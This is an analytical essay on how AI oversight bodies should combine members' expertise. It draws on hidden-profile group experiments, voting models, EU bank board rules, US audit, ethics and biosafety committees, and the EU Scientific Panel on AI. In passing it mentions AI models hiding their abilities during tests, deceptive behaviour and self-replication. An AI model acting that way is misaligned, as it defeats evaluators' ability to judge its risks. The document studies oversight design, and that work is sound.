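The case for the group standard depends on members sharing what they know before they decide. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether this happens in groups of four students. Each group had to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president.

Every candidate had sixteen attributes, which other people had already rated good, bad or neutral. Candidate A had the most good ones. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In others, each member read only part of them, and Stasser and Titus divided the attributes so that A looked worse than at least one rival on every member's sheet. The member's sheet in this table comes from the groups in which every sheet favoured B.

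| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| One member's sheet | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad | 1 good, 1 bad |

The four sheets together contained every attribute, so a group that exchanged everything could have found that A was best. Of the 18 groups whose members had all read the full profiles, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In 17 of those 38 groups, Stasser and Titus had given some members sheets that favoured B and others sheets that favoured C. They expected the disagreement to bring out more facts, but these groups did no better. In the other 21 groups, where every sheet favoured B, discussion raised the share of members who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

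A fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up than one that everyone knows, partly because fewer people can mention it. Suppose each of four members independently mentions any fact they know with a probability of 30%. A fact that all four know then comes up with probability $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, while a fact that only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time. Members also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so they are even less likely to mention facts that count against it.

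### From students to boards

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each alone leans towards guilty, although together they have more evidence of innocence than of guilt. On an oversight body deciding whether to approve a release, the two shared facts could be good test results in the developer's summary. The three private facts could be that a virology test was too easy, that the developer missed a legal deadline and that nobody had switched on a monitor. If the members voted without discussion, they would approve the release unanimously.

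Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups whose information was divided among their members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of the members' unique information the group mentioned, but only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on that information. These are correlations, but they suggest that whether a specialist's warning comes up matters more than how long the group discusses it. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's meta-analysis of 72 studies, covering 4,795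 groups, also found that teams performed better when they shared more information.

In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a similar task to 141 salaried board members of Dutch non-profit organisations rather than to students. Only about a fifth of the 47 groups chose the best candidate. The option that most members preferred at the start strongly influenced the result. The board members were nonetheless satisfied with how they had decided, so a body may not notice that it has this problem.

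Coffeng and colleagues gave 23 of the groups a discussion procedure. Some assigned each member one candidate to defend, and others listed pros and cons. Members who used a procedure felt they had weighed the options better, but their decisions were no better. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Both experiments also made pooling information harder than it needs to be on a real panel. The Dutch board members had to memorise their sheets without taking notes and then hand them back, and nobody told them explicitly that their colleagues had different information. Members of an oversight body can keep the file open, and they know that the virologist has read things the lawyer hasn't. When Sharika and colleagues let participants make notes, 23 of 44 groups chose correctly, which is far more than a fifth, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

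Familiarity among members also seems to help. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a criminal case. When important clues were divided among the members, groups in which at least two people already knew each other did better than groups of strangers. Members of a body that meets only twice a year have little chance to get to know one another.

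### What helps members use each other's facts

Good incentives do not ensure that a group decides well. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which all members had the same goal and earned money for choosing well, yet groups chose the worse option most of the time.

The order of discussion seems to matter more. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of groups found the best option when members exchanged facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first. The chair of an oversight body could therefore ask for every specialist's findings before anyone says how they intend to vote.

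The evidence on whether disagreement helps is mixed. Stasser and Titus found no benefit. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, found one in a larger experiment with 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved the problem, while groups that started out divided solved it more often. Real disagreement may work better than staged disagreement. According to Nicholson and colleagues, assigning members to defend particular options brought out more facts in one study but didn't improve the decisions.

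It also helps if members believe that a question has an answer they can find. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, groups of students discussing a murder mystery did better when they thought they had enough evidence to solve it than when they thought they could only make a judgment. An oversight body could apply this by asking "Is this test flawed?" separately from "Is this risk acceptable?", because the first question usually has an answer that members can look for together.

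Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of groups would fail at a hidden profile even if members exchanged every fact, because people cling to their first preference and judge new facts in its light. Written reports from each specialist would therefore get the facts to the other members, but may not change their minds. It would probably help if members read the reports before forming a preference.

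Groups of AI models have similar trouble. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) presents 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models, prompted by consistent failures in earlier tests. *Consilience* (2026) adds that more agents or more rounds of discussion don't guarantee better reasoning. So an oversight body can't assume that several AI models debating the same file will find what its members missed.

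### Whether members recognise the expert

Once a specialist has spoken, the others still have to decide how much to trust them. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* discusses experiments by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs of people made visual judgments together. Pairs did better than their better member would have done alone when the two had similar ability, and worse when their abilities were very different.

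Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are but don't correct for how reliable that confidence is. If $s_1$ is the sensitivity of the better partner and $s_2$ that of the weaker one, the model gives the pair a sensitivity of

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This exceeds $s_1$ only if $s_2/s_1$ is greater than $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. Below that ratio, the harm from the weaker partner's confident mistakes outweighs the benefit of their correct answers. Judging an image is much simpler than judging a safety case, so the exact figure doesn't apply to oversight panels. But the model suggests that a confident non-specialist can make a panel's judgment worse, and that a large difference in skill is more dangerous than a small one.

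People also judge others' competence partly by whether they agree with them. In research that Nicholson and colleagues describe, participants who received information supporting their own preference rated their partner as more competent than did participants who received contrary information. A member who evaluates AI models may therefore lose credibility when reporting unwelcome test results, even though those are the results the body most needs to hear.

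Nicholson and colleagues list greater openness about who knows what as one of the few measures that have improved both information sharing and decisions. An oversight body can do this easily by naming the specialists in each area before the discussion begins. Experience may be less help in showing members whom to trust. In many jobs, people learn this by seeing who turns out to be right, but a body that delays a release seldom finds out whether the model would have caused harm.

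### Collective intelligence

Some psychologists think that how members work together matters more than how able each member is. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported two studies in which 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The researchers called the common factor collective intelligence and found that it was only weakly related to the members' average or highest intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions in photographs of people's eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

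In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested these claims in three studies with 312 people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and more equal turn-taking did not help. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, published a reanalysis of 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members collaborated predicted it better than their individual skill did. The larger dataset makes a general factor more credible, but the relative importance of individual skill is still disputed, and the reanalysis was not independent of the original team.

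Neither side's results show that a panel can do without specialists, because the tasks needed little expert knowledge. A group of lawyers can't judge whether a virology test is too easy, however well they take turns speaking. But even if the panel has a virologist, a chair who talks through most of the meeting may keep her from saying that the test is too easy. She should probably speak more than the others on that question, so equal speaking time isn't the right goal either.

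### What a majority vote does to a specialist's judgment

In the earlier example of a five-member panel, majority voting was less accurate than the specialist alone. A three-member panel makes it easy to work out how accurate the other members must be for voting to help. Suppose a researcher, a lawyer and an auditor have to answer three independent questions, one about model evaluations, one about law and one about risk management. Each is right 90% of the time in their own area and 60% of the time outside it, and their errors are independent. On any one question, the majority is right with probability

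$$0.6^2 + 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.792.$$

The first term covers cases where both non-specialists are right, and the second covers cases where the specialist and exactly one non-specialist are right. The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the specialist alone. It gets all three questions right only 49.7% of the time ($0.792^3$), compared with 72.9% ($0.9^3$) if each specialist decides their own question.

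The vote differs from the specialist's view only when both non-specialists disagree with the specialist. They correct a mistake on 3.6% of questions ($0.6^2 \times 0.1$) but overturn a correct answer on 14.4% ($0.4^2 \times 0.9$). If training raises their accuracy outside their own areas to 80%, they correct a mistake on 6.4% of questions and overturn a correct answer on 3.6%. The majority is then right on any one question 92.8% of the time, and on all three 79.9% of the time.

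The break-even point is where corrections and wrongful reversals are equally likely. If specialists are right with probability $p$ and non-specialists with probability $q$, this happens when

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 9, so $q/(1-q)$ must be 3 and $q$ must be 75%. A better specialist raises this threshold, to about 81% when $p = 0.95$. More non-specialists lower it slightly, to about 71% when there are four of them and $p = 0.9$.

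A floor can therefore be too low for a majority vote to match the specialist's accuracy. Training that raises the other two members from 60% to 70% brings the three-member panel to 86.8%, which is still worse than leaving the question to the specialist. The relevant accuracy, however, is members' accuracy after the specialist has explained the evidence and answered their questions. Someone who would be right only 60% of the time alone may well reach 80% after a good explanation, provided they know enough to follow it. This is the main reason to define the floor as the ability to follow and question a specialist rather than as a score on a general knowledge test.

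Correlated errors weaken the case for voting. If both non-specialists rely on the same summary from the developer, they may be right or wrong together. Their shared vote then always wins, and the panel is right only 80% of the time even with the better-trained members. Suppose this happens on a fraction $r$ of questions, and their errors are independent on the rest. The majority's accuracy is

$$(1-r) \times 0.928 + r \times 0.8,$$

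which falls below the specialist's 90% once $r$ exceeds about 22%. If the specialist relies on the same faulty data as everyone else, all three can be wrong together and no voting rule will help. A body that raises its floor therefore also needs independent sources of evidence, or its members will have better training but make the same mistakes.

### Giving each question to the members competent in it

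A release decision combines the answers to several questions, and majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose our three members agree that a model may be released only if the release is lawful, the company can run the safeguards, and the tests show that the model is safe enough.

| Member | Tests adequate? | Lawful? | Safeguards workable? | Approve release? |
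|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority thinks that the release meets it, yet all three members oppose the release. The majority's answers are therefore inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining members' views can rule out such contradictions if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally and treats all questions alike.

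The body would refuse the release if it voted on that question alone, but approve it if it voted on each of the three conditions and let those results decide. List and Pettit describe a third option, the distributed premise-based procedure, in which only the members competent in a question answer it, and their answers together determine the result. Here the researcher finds the tests inadequate, the lawyer finds the release unlawful and the auditor finds the safeguards unworkable, so the body would refuse. Majority voting on each condition would approve the release even though every specialist had found a serious problem in their own field.

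Conversely, the distributed procedure would approve a release that all three members opposed if each member's only doubt lay outside their own field. A body that uses this procedure has to accept such results, or at least treat them as a reason to discuss the case again.

This table uses the accuracy figures above to compare the three methods on releases that either meet all three conditions (sound) or fail exactly one (flawed).

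| Method | Accuracy outside own area | Approves a sound release | Approves a flawed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the release itself | 60% | 24.7% | 5.9% |
| Majority vote on each question | 60% | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| Specialist decides each question | Not used | 72.9% | 8.1% |
| Majority vote on each question | 80% | 79.9% | 6.2% |

A direct vote on the release approves few flawed models but also blocks three-quarters of the sound ones. If members know little outside their own areas, the distributed procedure approves fewer flawed models and blocks fewer sound ones than taking a majority vote on each question. It loses both advantages if training raises members' accuracy outside their own areas to 80%.

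### The power of a lone expert

Critics can object that the distributed procedure gives unchecked specialists too much power, because a developer has to mislead or win over only the one person who settles a question. Suppose the researcher always reports that the tests are adequate. A model that fails only on the tests then gets through with probability $0.9^2$, or 81%. Under majority voting with 80% accuracy outside members' own areas, the probability is about 31%, because the lawyer and the auditor can outvote the researcher. If the distributed procedure also requires a second, honest evaluation specialist to approve the tests, the probability falls to 8.1%.

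An honest specialist may still judge badly because their knowledge is out of date or they are too fond of a test they designed. If no other member can follow their reasoning, the others will tend to defer to them, even when the rules give everyone a vote.

Someone also has to decide which field a question belongs to. Whether a monitoring system is adequate, for example, is partly a technical question and partly a governance question, so whoever assigns it to a field may determine the answer. No specialist has particular authority over how much risk is acceptable, so the whole body should decide that.

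These objections are reasons not to leave one expert unchecked, but they don't rule out using expertise in the decision. A body could let specialists answer factual questions with written reasons, and allow any other member to challenge an answer and send it to a second specialist. Such challenges are useful only if the other members have the minimum level of skill, and the body needs a second specialist, either among its members or from outside. European bank regulators likewise want several members to be knowledgeable in each main area, so that the board can debate its decisions.

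### Company boards whose directors share skills

Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren (2018), in *Director skill sets*, looked for evidence on whether overlapping skills help real boards, which laboratory groups and invented panels can't show. Since 2010, a US rule has required public companies to explain why they chose each director. The researchers used a text-search program to sort these explanations into 20 kinds of skill. Their sample covers 1,031 companies outside finance and utilities between 2010 and 2013, or 3,218 company-years. The average director had about three skills, and the typical board had ten different ones.

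They measured performance mainly by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Boards with more kinds of skill tended to have a lower Q, by about 2.4% for every three extra skills. To measure overlap, Adams and colleagues used the Blau index,

$$B = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of all the directors' skills that fall into category $k$. If three directors each have finance and legal skills, $B$ is 0.5. If the same three have six different skills between them, $B$ is 0.83. Boards with a higher index, and so less overlap, also tended to have a lower Q. Adams and colleagues think that directors with little common ground find it harder to communicate.

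Share prices offer some support for this explanation. When the only director with a particular skill left a board, the share price reaction was 0.96 percentage points better than for other departures. This is some evidence against the group standard, which treats such a director as especially valuable. But the analysis included only 343 departures, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

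The pattern may not be causal, because struggling companies might look for directors with new skills. Adams and colleagues tried to rule this out using two facts that could affect a board's skills without directly affecting performance: how long a company had to respond to the new rule before its annual filing, and whether it was near a major airport. This gave an estimated 32% fall in Q for the same three extra skills. Adams and colleagues call that estimate too large, and statistical tests suggested that the two facts predicted skills too weakly to give a reliable size. Being near an airport may also improve performance directly. Adams and colleagues consider their results suggestive of a causal effect, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. *Do Opposites Attract?* (Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja, 2012) also reports a negative relation for boards with more dispersed expertise, which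 makes the pattern more credible but doesn't settle its cause.

The study also provides little evidence about the minimum range of skills a board needs. A board of nine accountants would have perfect overlap on the Blau index but no legal expertise. In the study's data, boards with less overlap also tended to have more kinds of skill, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was too little common ground or too many subjects. Tobin's Q reflects what investors expect to earn, which is a poor guide to whether a board would notice a dangerous model. A retailer can do without a scientist on its board, but an oversight body can't drop biosecurity to make its discussions easier. If it wants more common ground, it has to teach its members more of each other's subjects or appoint people who already know two of them.

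## How existing law divides skills between members and the group

EU law on bank boards is probably the fullest legal version of the mixed standard. Legislators wrote its skill requirements after the 2008 financial crisis, when some boards had failed to challenge executives who took excessive risks. Under the Capital Requirements Directive, each board member needs sufficient knowledge, skills and experience, and the board as a whole needs enough to understand the bank's activities and main risks. ESMA and EBA explain how to apply both requirements in joint guidelines, whose revised draft dates from February 2026.

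The draft has not yet replaced the 2021 guidelines, which EBA lists as in force. The consultation closed in May 2026. EBA's slides on the draft, *Public Hearing* (2026), give the end of February 2027 as the target for the final version. The draft had set 31 December 2026 as the latest start date for the new rules.

The final text may be less strict. According to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), EBA has already simplified several requirements in its separate guidelines on internal governance in response to concerns that the draft was too prescriptive. But the basic division between members and board will probably remain, since ESMA and EBA mostly limited their changes to those that a 2024 amendment to the directive required.

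### What each director needs and what the board needs

Under paragraph 62 of the draft, each director must have an up-to-date understanding of the bank's business and risks, including areas that a colleague runs, because the directors answer for all of them together. A director who looks after lending, for example, must also understand something of computer security and financial reporting. The minimum required in each area rises with a director's responsibilities, so the executive in charge of lending must know more about credit risk than a part-time director does.

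ESMA and EBA require each member to have an "appropriate" understanding but do not define the word, so one bank could accept a day's course while another expects a year of study. They are clearer about how to judge a person's knowledge. A degree or years in a job are not enough evidence, and the bank should also look at what the person did in the job and how complex the business was.

Paragraphs 74 to 77 of the draft cover the board as a group. The board must collectively understand fourteen areas, including financial reporting, risk management, the legal environment and strategic planning. Under paragraph 75, for each area of knowledge the business requires, the board must also have enough knowledgeable members to discuss its decisions. The draft gives no number, but a discussion takes at least two people, so each area needs at least two knowledgeable members.

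Two knowledgeable members per area may still be too few, because people miss meetings. If each member independently attends 90% of meetings, two members are both present 81% of the time. With three, at least two are present 97% of the time. Having two knowledgeable members in each of fourteen areas requires 28 specialist ratings. A board of 20 can reach that if its members cover one or two areas each, while on a board of seven every member must cover four.

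Banks must apply these criteria separately to the executives who run the bank and to the directors who supervise them. The supervising directors therefore can't count the bank's chief risk officer as their risk specialist. They need enough knowledge among themselves to challenge that officer's decisions.

AI falls under one of the list's fourteen areas, information technology and security, which includes the requirements of the EU's AI Act. ESMA and EBA also consider it essential that a board thoroughly understands the AI applications its bank uses and their risks. A single area may be enough for a bank that buys a model to score loan applicants. A body that oversees the developer of such a model would have to split that area into several, because someone who knows the AI Act may not be able to tell whether a safety test works.

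Some of the requirements concern what members do with their knowledge. Members must collectively be able to present their views and influence decisions, and the fourteen areas include experience in building a culture of probing and challenging the board's decisions. This addition is sensible because groups in hidden-profile experiments often failed to use facts that one member knew. An annex of useful personal skills goes further, describing a good director as someone who withholds consent from a product when they cannot gauge its risks because they don't understand its architecture or basic assumptions. Few rules state a non-specialist's duty so plainly, though the annex is only a list for banks to consider.

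In paragraph 157, ESMA and EBA write that a weakness in a board's overall composition need not make any particular member unsuitable. If the only director who knows computer security retires, for example, the board has a gap, but the remaining directors are as competent as before. Under the every-member standard, by contrast, each of them would be at fault for not knowing computer security.

When a bank assesses a candidate, it must also consider what that person would add to the board's collective knowledge, so the right choice depends partly on who is already on the board. If a board has two accountants and no security specialist, a third accountant may be the wrong choice, even an excellent one.

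### From the comparison to the remedy

For example, a hypothetical bank might have seven supervising directors, one of whom knows information technology well, and decide to let an AI model approve small loans.

1. **The change triggers a check.** A bank must reassess its board when its business model, strategy or structure changes materially, and also when members join or leave. Without such an event, significant banks must reassess at least once a year and others at least every two years. If nothing relevant has changed, the bank can simply record that.
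2. **The bank compares what it has with what it needs.** It may use the skills matrix in Annex I, a separate spreadsheet that banks can adapt, or a method of its own that follows the guidelines. Here the comparison shows one knowledgeable director in an area where the board now needs a real discussion.
3. **Someone reports the result.** This falls to the nomination committee, a group of directors who assess candidates and the board's composition, or to the supervising directors if the bank has no such committee. They report to the full board even when they recommend no change.
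4. **The bank acts or explains.** The executives decide on the recommendations and must document their reasons for rejecting any of them. The bank tells its supervisor about material shortcomings, along with its planned remedies and a timeline.

The possible remedies are training one member or the whole board, dividing responsibilities differently, guarding against conflicts of interest, and adding or replacing members. In this case the bank might send two directors on a course and recruit a second technology specialist. Merely giving the existing specialist more responsibility would make the board more dependent on that person.

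A weakness of the third step is that directors grade their own board. ESMA and EBA reduce the problem by telling them to look at conduct as well as qualifications. A reassessment should consider attendance, how well information reaches the board, and whether one person or a small group dominates its decisions. A matrix can't show any of these, so a board could get full marks in every column even if its chair makes every decision.

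An unsuitable individual is a more serious problem than a gap in the group's skills. The bank must not appoint that person, or must replace them if they already have a seat. The only exception is for shortcomings in knowledge, skills or experience that are easy to remedy, so it does not cover dishonesty.

A public authority then checks the bank's work. It can interview candidates, read the supporting documents and sit in on board meetings as an observer. If a bank doesn't prove that a candidate is suitable, the authority should object to the appointment unless the bank can fix the shortcoming. The authority can also order training, change how the board divides its tasks, remove a member and, as a last resort, withdraw the bank's licence. For executives and chairs at large banks, the authority should receive the application at least 30 working days before the person starts.

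### Did competent boards lose less in the financial crisis?

All this effort assumes that competent boards oversee banks better. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, tested this assumption on Germany's 29 largest banks, several of which had lost heavily on American mortgage securities. They collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members, about 20 per bank, and compared each board's competence with its bank's losses.

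VoxEU's *Board incompetence and subprime crisis* measured board members' competence by 14 criteria taken from their biographies, of which three concerned education, six experience in finance and five experience in management. Board members at private banks had much more financial and management experience than those at state-owned banks. Across the sample, lower competence in finance was associated with larger losses.

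The comparison between the two kinds of bank is useful because they competed in the same market under the same regulation, but they differed in more than their boards. State-owned banks had political owners, and until 2005 state guarantees had let them borrow cheaply, so many had more money than they could invest profitably at home. Such a bank could have had both an inexperienced board and large losses without the first causing the second. With only 29 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of inexperienced boards from the effects of political ownership and cheap borrowing.

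VoxEU also acknowledges that the researchers couldn't observe monitoring directly. They knew whether a director had worked in finance but not whether that director had ever asked about mortgage securities.

The study has another limit for choosing between the standards, because an average doesn't show how experience is spread across a board. Suppose we score each director on a board of 20 from 0 to 6 for experience in finance. The average is 1.5 if five directors score 6 and the rest score 0, but it is also 1.5 if ten score 1 and ten score 2. The first board has specialists but no minimum that every director meets, while the second has a low minimum and no specialists. Evidence that boards with more financial experience lost less would therefore support both a minimum for every director and the use of specialists, without showing which explained the smaller losses.

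However, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. They think the experts supported the extra risk. This is plausible, since a bank's shareholders keep the gains from a risky strategy while depositors and taxpayers bear part of the losses.

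The two findings can both be true. A director with no background in finance may miss a risk, while an expert may see it and approve it because the shareholders stand to gain. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) write in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* that studies of many countries have confirmed the link between competent supervision and bank performance. The American result makes that too confident as a general claim about expertise. An AI oversight body could have the same problem if it recruits evaluators who understand a model's dangers but share the developer's appetite for risk.

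In the 2024 study, Hau and colleagues also found that board competence in Germany had improved only slightly despite legislation, and that public banks still lagged behind. Career histories are a poor measure of what directors learn through training, so the findings could understate the improvement. But they suggest that a legal duty to be competent doesn't quickly change who sits on a board. The researchers recommend that bank supervisors systematically measure, track and report board competence.

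### Three American rules

The US rule for audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor, is much simpler than the European one. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 407 led to a rule that a public company must disclose whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if not, why not.

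The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, defines the expert by five attributes. The expert must understand accounting principles and financial statements, internal controls over financial reporting, and the work of an audit committee. They must also be able to assess how accounting principles apply to estimates and reserves, and have experience with accounts about as complex as the company's own. This definition is far more precise than "appropriate understanding", and it depends on what someone can do rather than which degree they hold.

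On its own, section 407 encourages the group standard for a single skill area but doesn't enforce it, because a company may explain why it has no expert. The stock exchanges also set a minimum for every audit committee member. Nasdaq requires each member to be able to read and understand basic financial statements when appointed, while the New York Stock Exchange lets members become financially literate within a reasonable time afterwards. Both exchanges also require at least one member with deeper financial experience. Together, the rules create a mixed standard with one specialist.

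One specialist can be too few even in a single area. A former accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee, and the committee still did not stop the fraud. The Commission tried to keep other members from leaving everything to the expert by providing that naming someone as the expert doesn't increase that person's legal duties or reduce anyone else's. An audit committee can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them. An adviser whom management chose and could dismiss would be a weak check on management.

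In the United States, research ethics boards must have the required skills as a group. These boards, called institutional review boards, must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. Federal regulation 45 CFR 46.107 requires each board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds who together have the expertise to review the research their institution usually does. The board must include people who know the relevant law, the institution's commitments and professional standards, but the regulation doesn't list subjects that every member must understand.

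At least one member must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. One person can fill the last two roles, but a board of five excellent scientists would break the rule. Under the next section of the regulation, a full meeting cannot approve research unless a nonscientific member is present. This is presumably because a scientist may see what a study could discover more easily than what it would be like to take part in it.

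When a study goes beyond the members' knowledge, the board may invite outside experts to help with the review, but the experts can't vote. A member with a conflict of interest can't take part in the review, except to provide information that the board requests. The board can therefore hear from people who know the subject while leaving the decision to members who have no stake in it. But the regulation relies on the board to notice when a study is beyond its knowledge. Five members who know nothing about a new kind of brain implant may not realise what they should ask or whom they should consult.

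The rule for biosafety committees partly solves this problem by linking certain skills to certain work. An institution that receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research on recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have a biosafety committee to review the experiments. Under the April 2024 version of the NIH Guidelines, the committee needs at least five members who together have expertise in the technology and the ability to assess risks to public health and the environment. At least two members must come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community.

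The other specialists required depend on the experiments. Some work with plants requires a member who knows how to contain plants and their pests, and some work with animals requires one who knows animal containment. If the institution runs a high-containment laboratory, its biological safety officer must be a member. The institution must have the required expertise on the committee before the work starts, so the committee doesn't find out during a review that it lacks it. This is a group standard, and the list of areas the group must cover grows with the hazards.

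Biosafety committees may also use consultants to fill some gaps in expertise that a bank would have to fill on the board itself. For research that puts modified genetic material into people, the committee can get the expertise it needs from consultants. The NIH also recommends that it have people who know the law, professional standards and community attitudes, either as members or as available consultants.

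| Body | What each member needs | What the group needs | Use of outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank board | Appropriate understanding of every area | Every area covered, with enough knowledgeable members for a discussion | Contractors may carry out control work, but the board stays responsible |
| US audit committee | Ability to understand financial statements | One financial expert | The committee hires its own advisers at the company's expense |
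| US research ethics board | No set level in any subject | Expertise suited to the research, and at least one scientist, one nonscientist and one outsider | They advise but can't vote |
| US biosafety committee | No set level in any subject | Expertise suited to the hazards, and two community members | They can supply some of the expertise |

None of the four bodies requires specialist skill of every member. The two that set a minimum standard for every member oversee a company on behalf of others and deal with the same accounts and risks year after year. The other two review separate research projects, which may concern cancer drugs at one meeting and school surveys at the next, so it would be hard to say in advance what every member should understand.

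### What carries over to AI

Like a bank board, a body that oversees a frontier developer watches the same company for years. Its members have time to learn a fixed set of subjects, so requiring every member to have a minimum knowledge of them makes sense. But like a biosafety committee, the body also needs different specialists as the hazards change, which they do as models improve. If a new model can help with laboratory work, the body needs a virologist it didn't need a year earlier. One solution, modeled on the biosafety rule, is to agree beforehand that the body can't approve the release of a model above a certain biological capability threshold unless a biosecurity specialist takes part.

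The annual European timetable would be too slow on its own for an AI oversight body. A bank's main risks may change little between annual reviews, but an AI developer can release several models in that time. The triggers for an extra review are therefore more useful here than the yearly date. Natural triggers would be new capabilities, new kinds of customer and the departure of a member.

The separation of executives from supervisors is easy to apply to AI oversight. A safety committee can ask the developer's engineers to explain a result, but it should not count them among its own specialists. The rules on research ethics board members with conflicts of interest are also useful, because many people who understand frontier models have ties to the companies that build them. A biosecurity expert who advises the developer could answer the body's questions and leave before the vote. The remaining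 members would still need to know enough to question what the expert told them, and the regulation for ethics boards does not ensure that they do.

Seats for nonscientists and community members address the risk to outsiders, which the bank rules largely ignore. The people who live near a laboratory are easy to identify, but a frontier model could harm almost anyone. Two community members can't represent the whole public, but they can ask why outsiders should accept a risk that the specialists have come to regard as normal.

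Other parts of the European system are harder to copy, especially the supervisor. If a bank exaggerates its directors' knowledge, the supervisor may interview them, reject an appointment or order a change. No comparable authority oversees the membership of the committees that six American companies promised in the White House accord. If a company rates its own committee members and nobody checks, it has an incentive to rate them generously, so its matrix would be worth little. The American research rules offer a weaker substitute. Ethics boards must keep a list of their members' qualifications and main expected contributions, and biosafety committees send members' biographical sketches to the NIH. An AI company could publish similar information, which would at least let outsiders see if a committee had no security specialist.

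Banking and accounting also have a more settled body of knowledge than AI does. Accountants learn common standards and pass examinations, and a director who has audited large companies has probably seen most of the problems that an audit committee faces. No comparable examination identifies people who can judge whether a dangerous model is hiding its abilities in a test. Even ten years in machine learning may be weak evidence of that skill, since many of the methods are newer than that. ESMA and EBA already warn banks against relying on degrees and time served, and the warning applies more strongly to AI. A better test would be to give candidates a real evaluation report with a known flaw and see whether they find it. Candidates who need only meet the minimum standard could instead be tested on whether they can follow and question a specialist's account of the flaw.

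## A large pool of experts and the small team that does the work: the EU Scientific Panel

The EU's Scientific Panel on AI has 60 members, but a team of three may do all the work on a given question. Even if the full panel covers every skill area, the three people who study the evidence may not, and the majority that votes on their findings may not either.

The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It helps develop evaluation methods and advises on which models pose systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can also send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

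The panel can't stop a release. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model and request changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The AI Office can also close the alert without taking any of these steps.

### Eight areas, at least one per person

The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026 for two years. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience and a record of research on AI or its effects, and they could not have a job or contract with an AI provider. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also required them to show expertise in at least one of eight areas.

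| Area | Examples from the call |
|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Benchmarks, adversarial testing, fundamental rights assessments, forecasting |
| Risk assessment | Risk modelling and estimation, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) |
| Technical risk mitigation | Safety training, filters, watermarks, incident response, internal audits |
| Misuse and deployment risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, manipulation, loss of control, discrimination |
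| Cyber offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Providers' own security | Preventing leaks or theft of model files |
| Emergent risks | Deceptive behaviour, self-replication, models that improve their own successors |
| Computing power | Measuring and verifying the computation used in training |

The last area matters because the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and someone has to check the developer's figure.

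In the notation used earlier, the call required that

$$\text{for every } i \text{ there is some } j \text{ with } a(i,j) \ge t.$$

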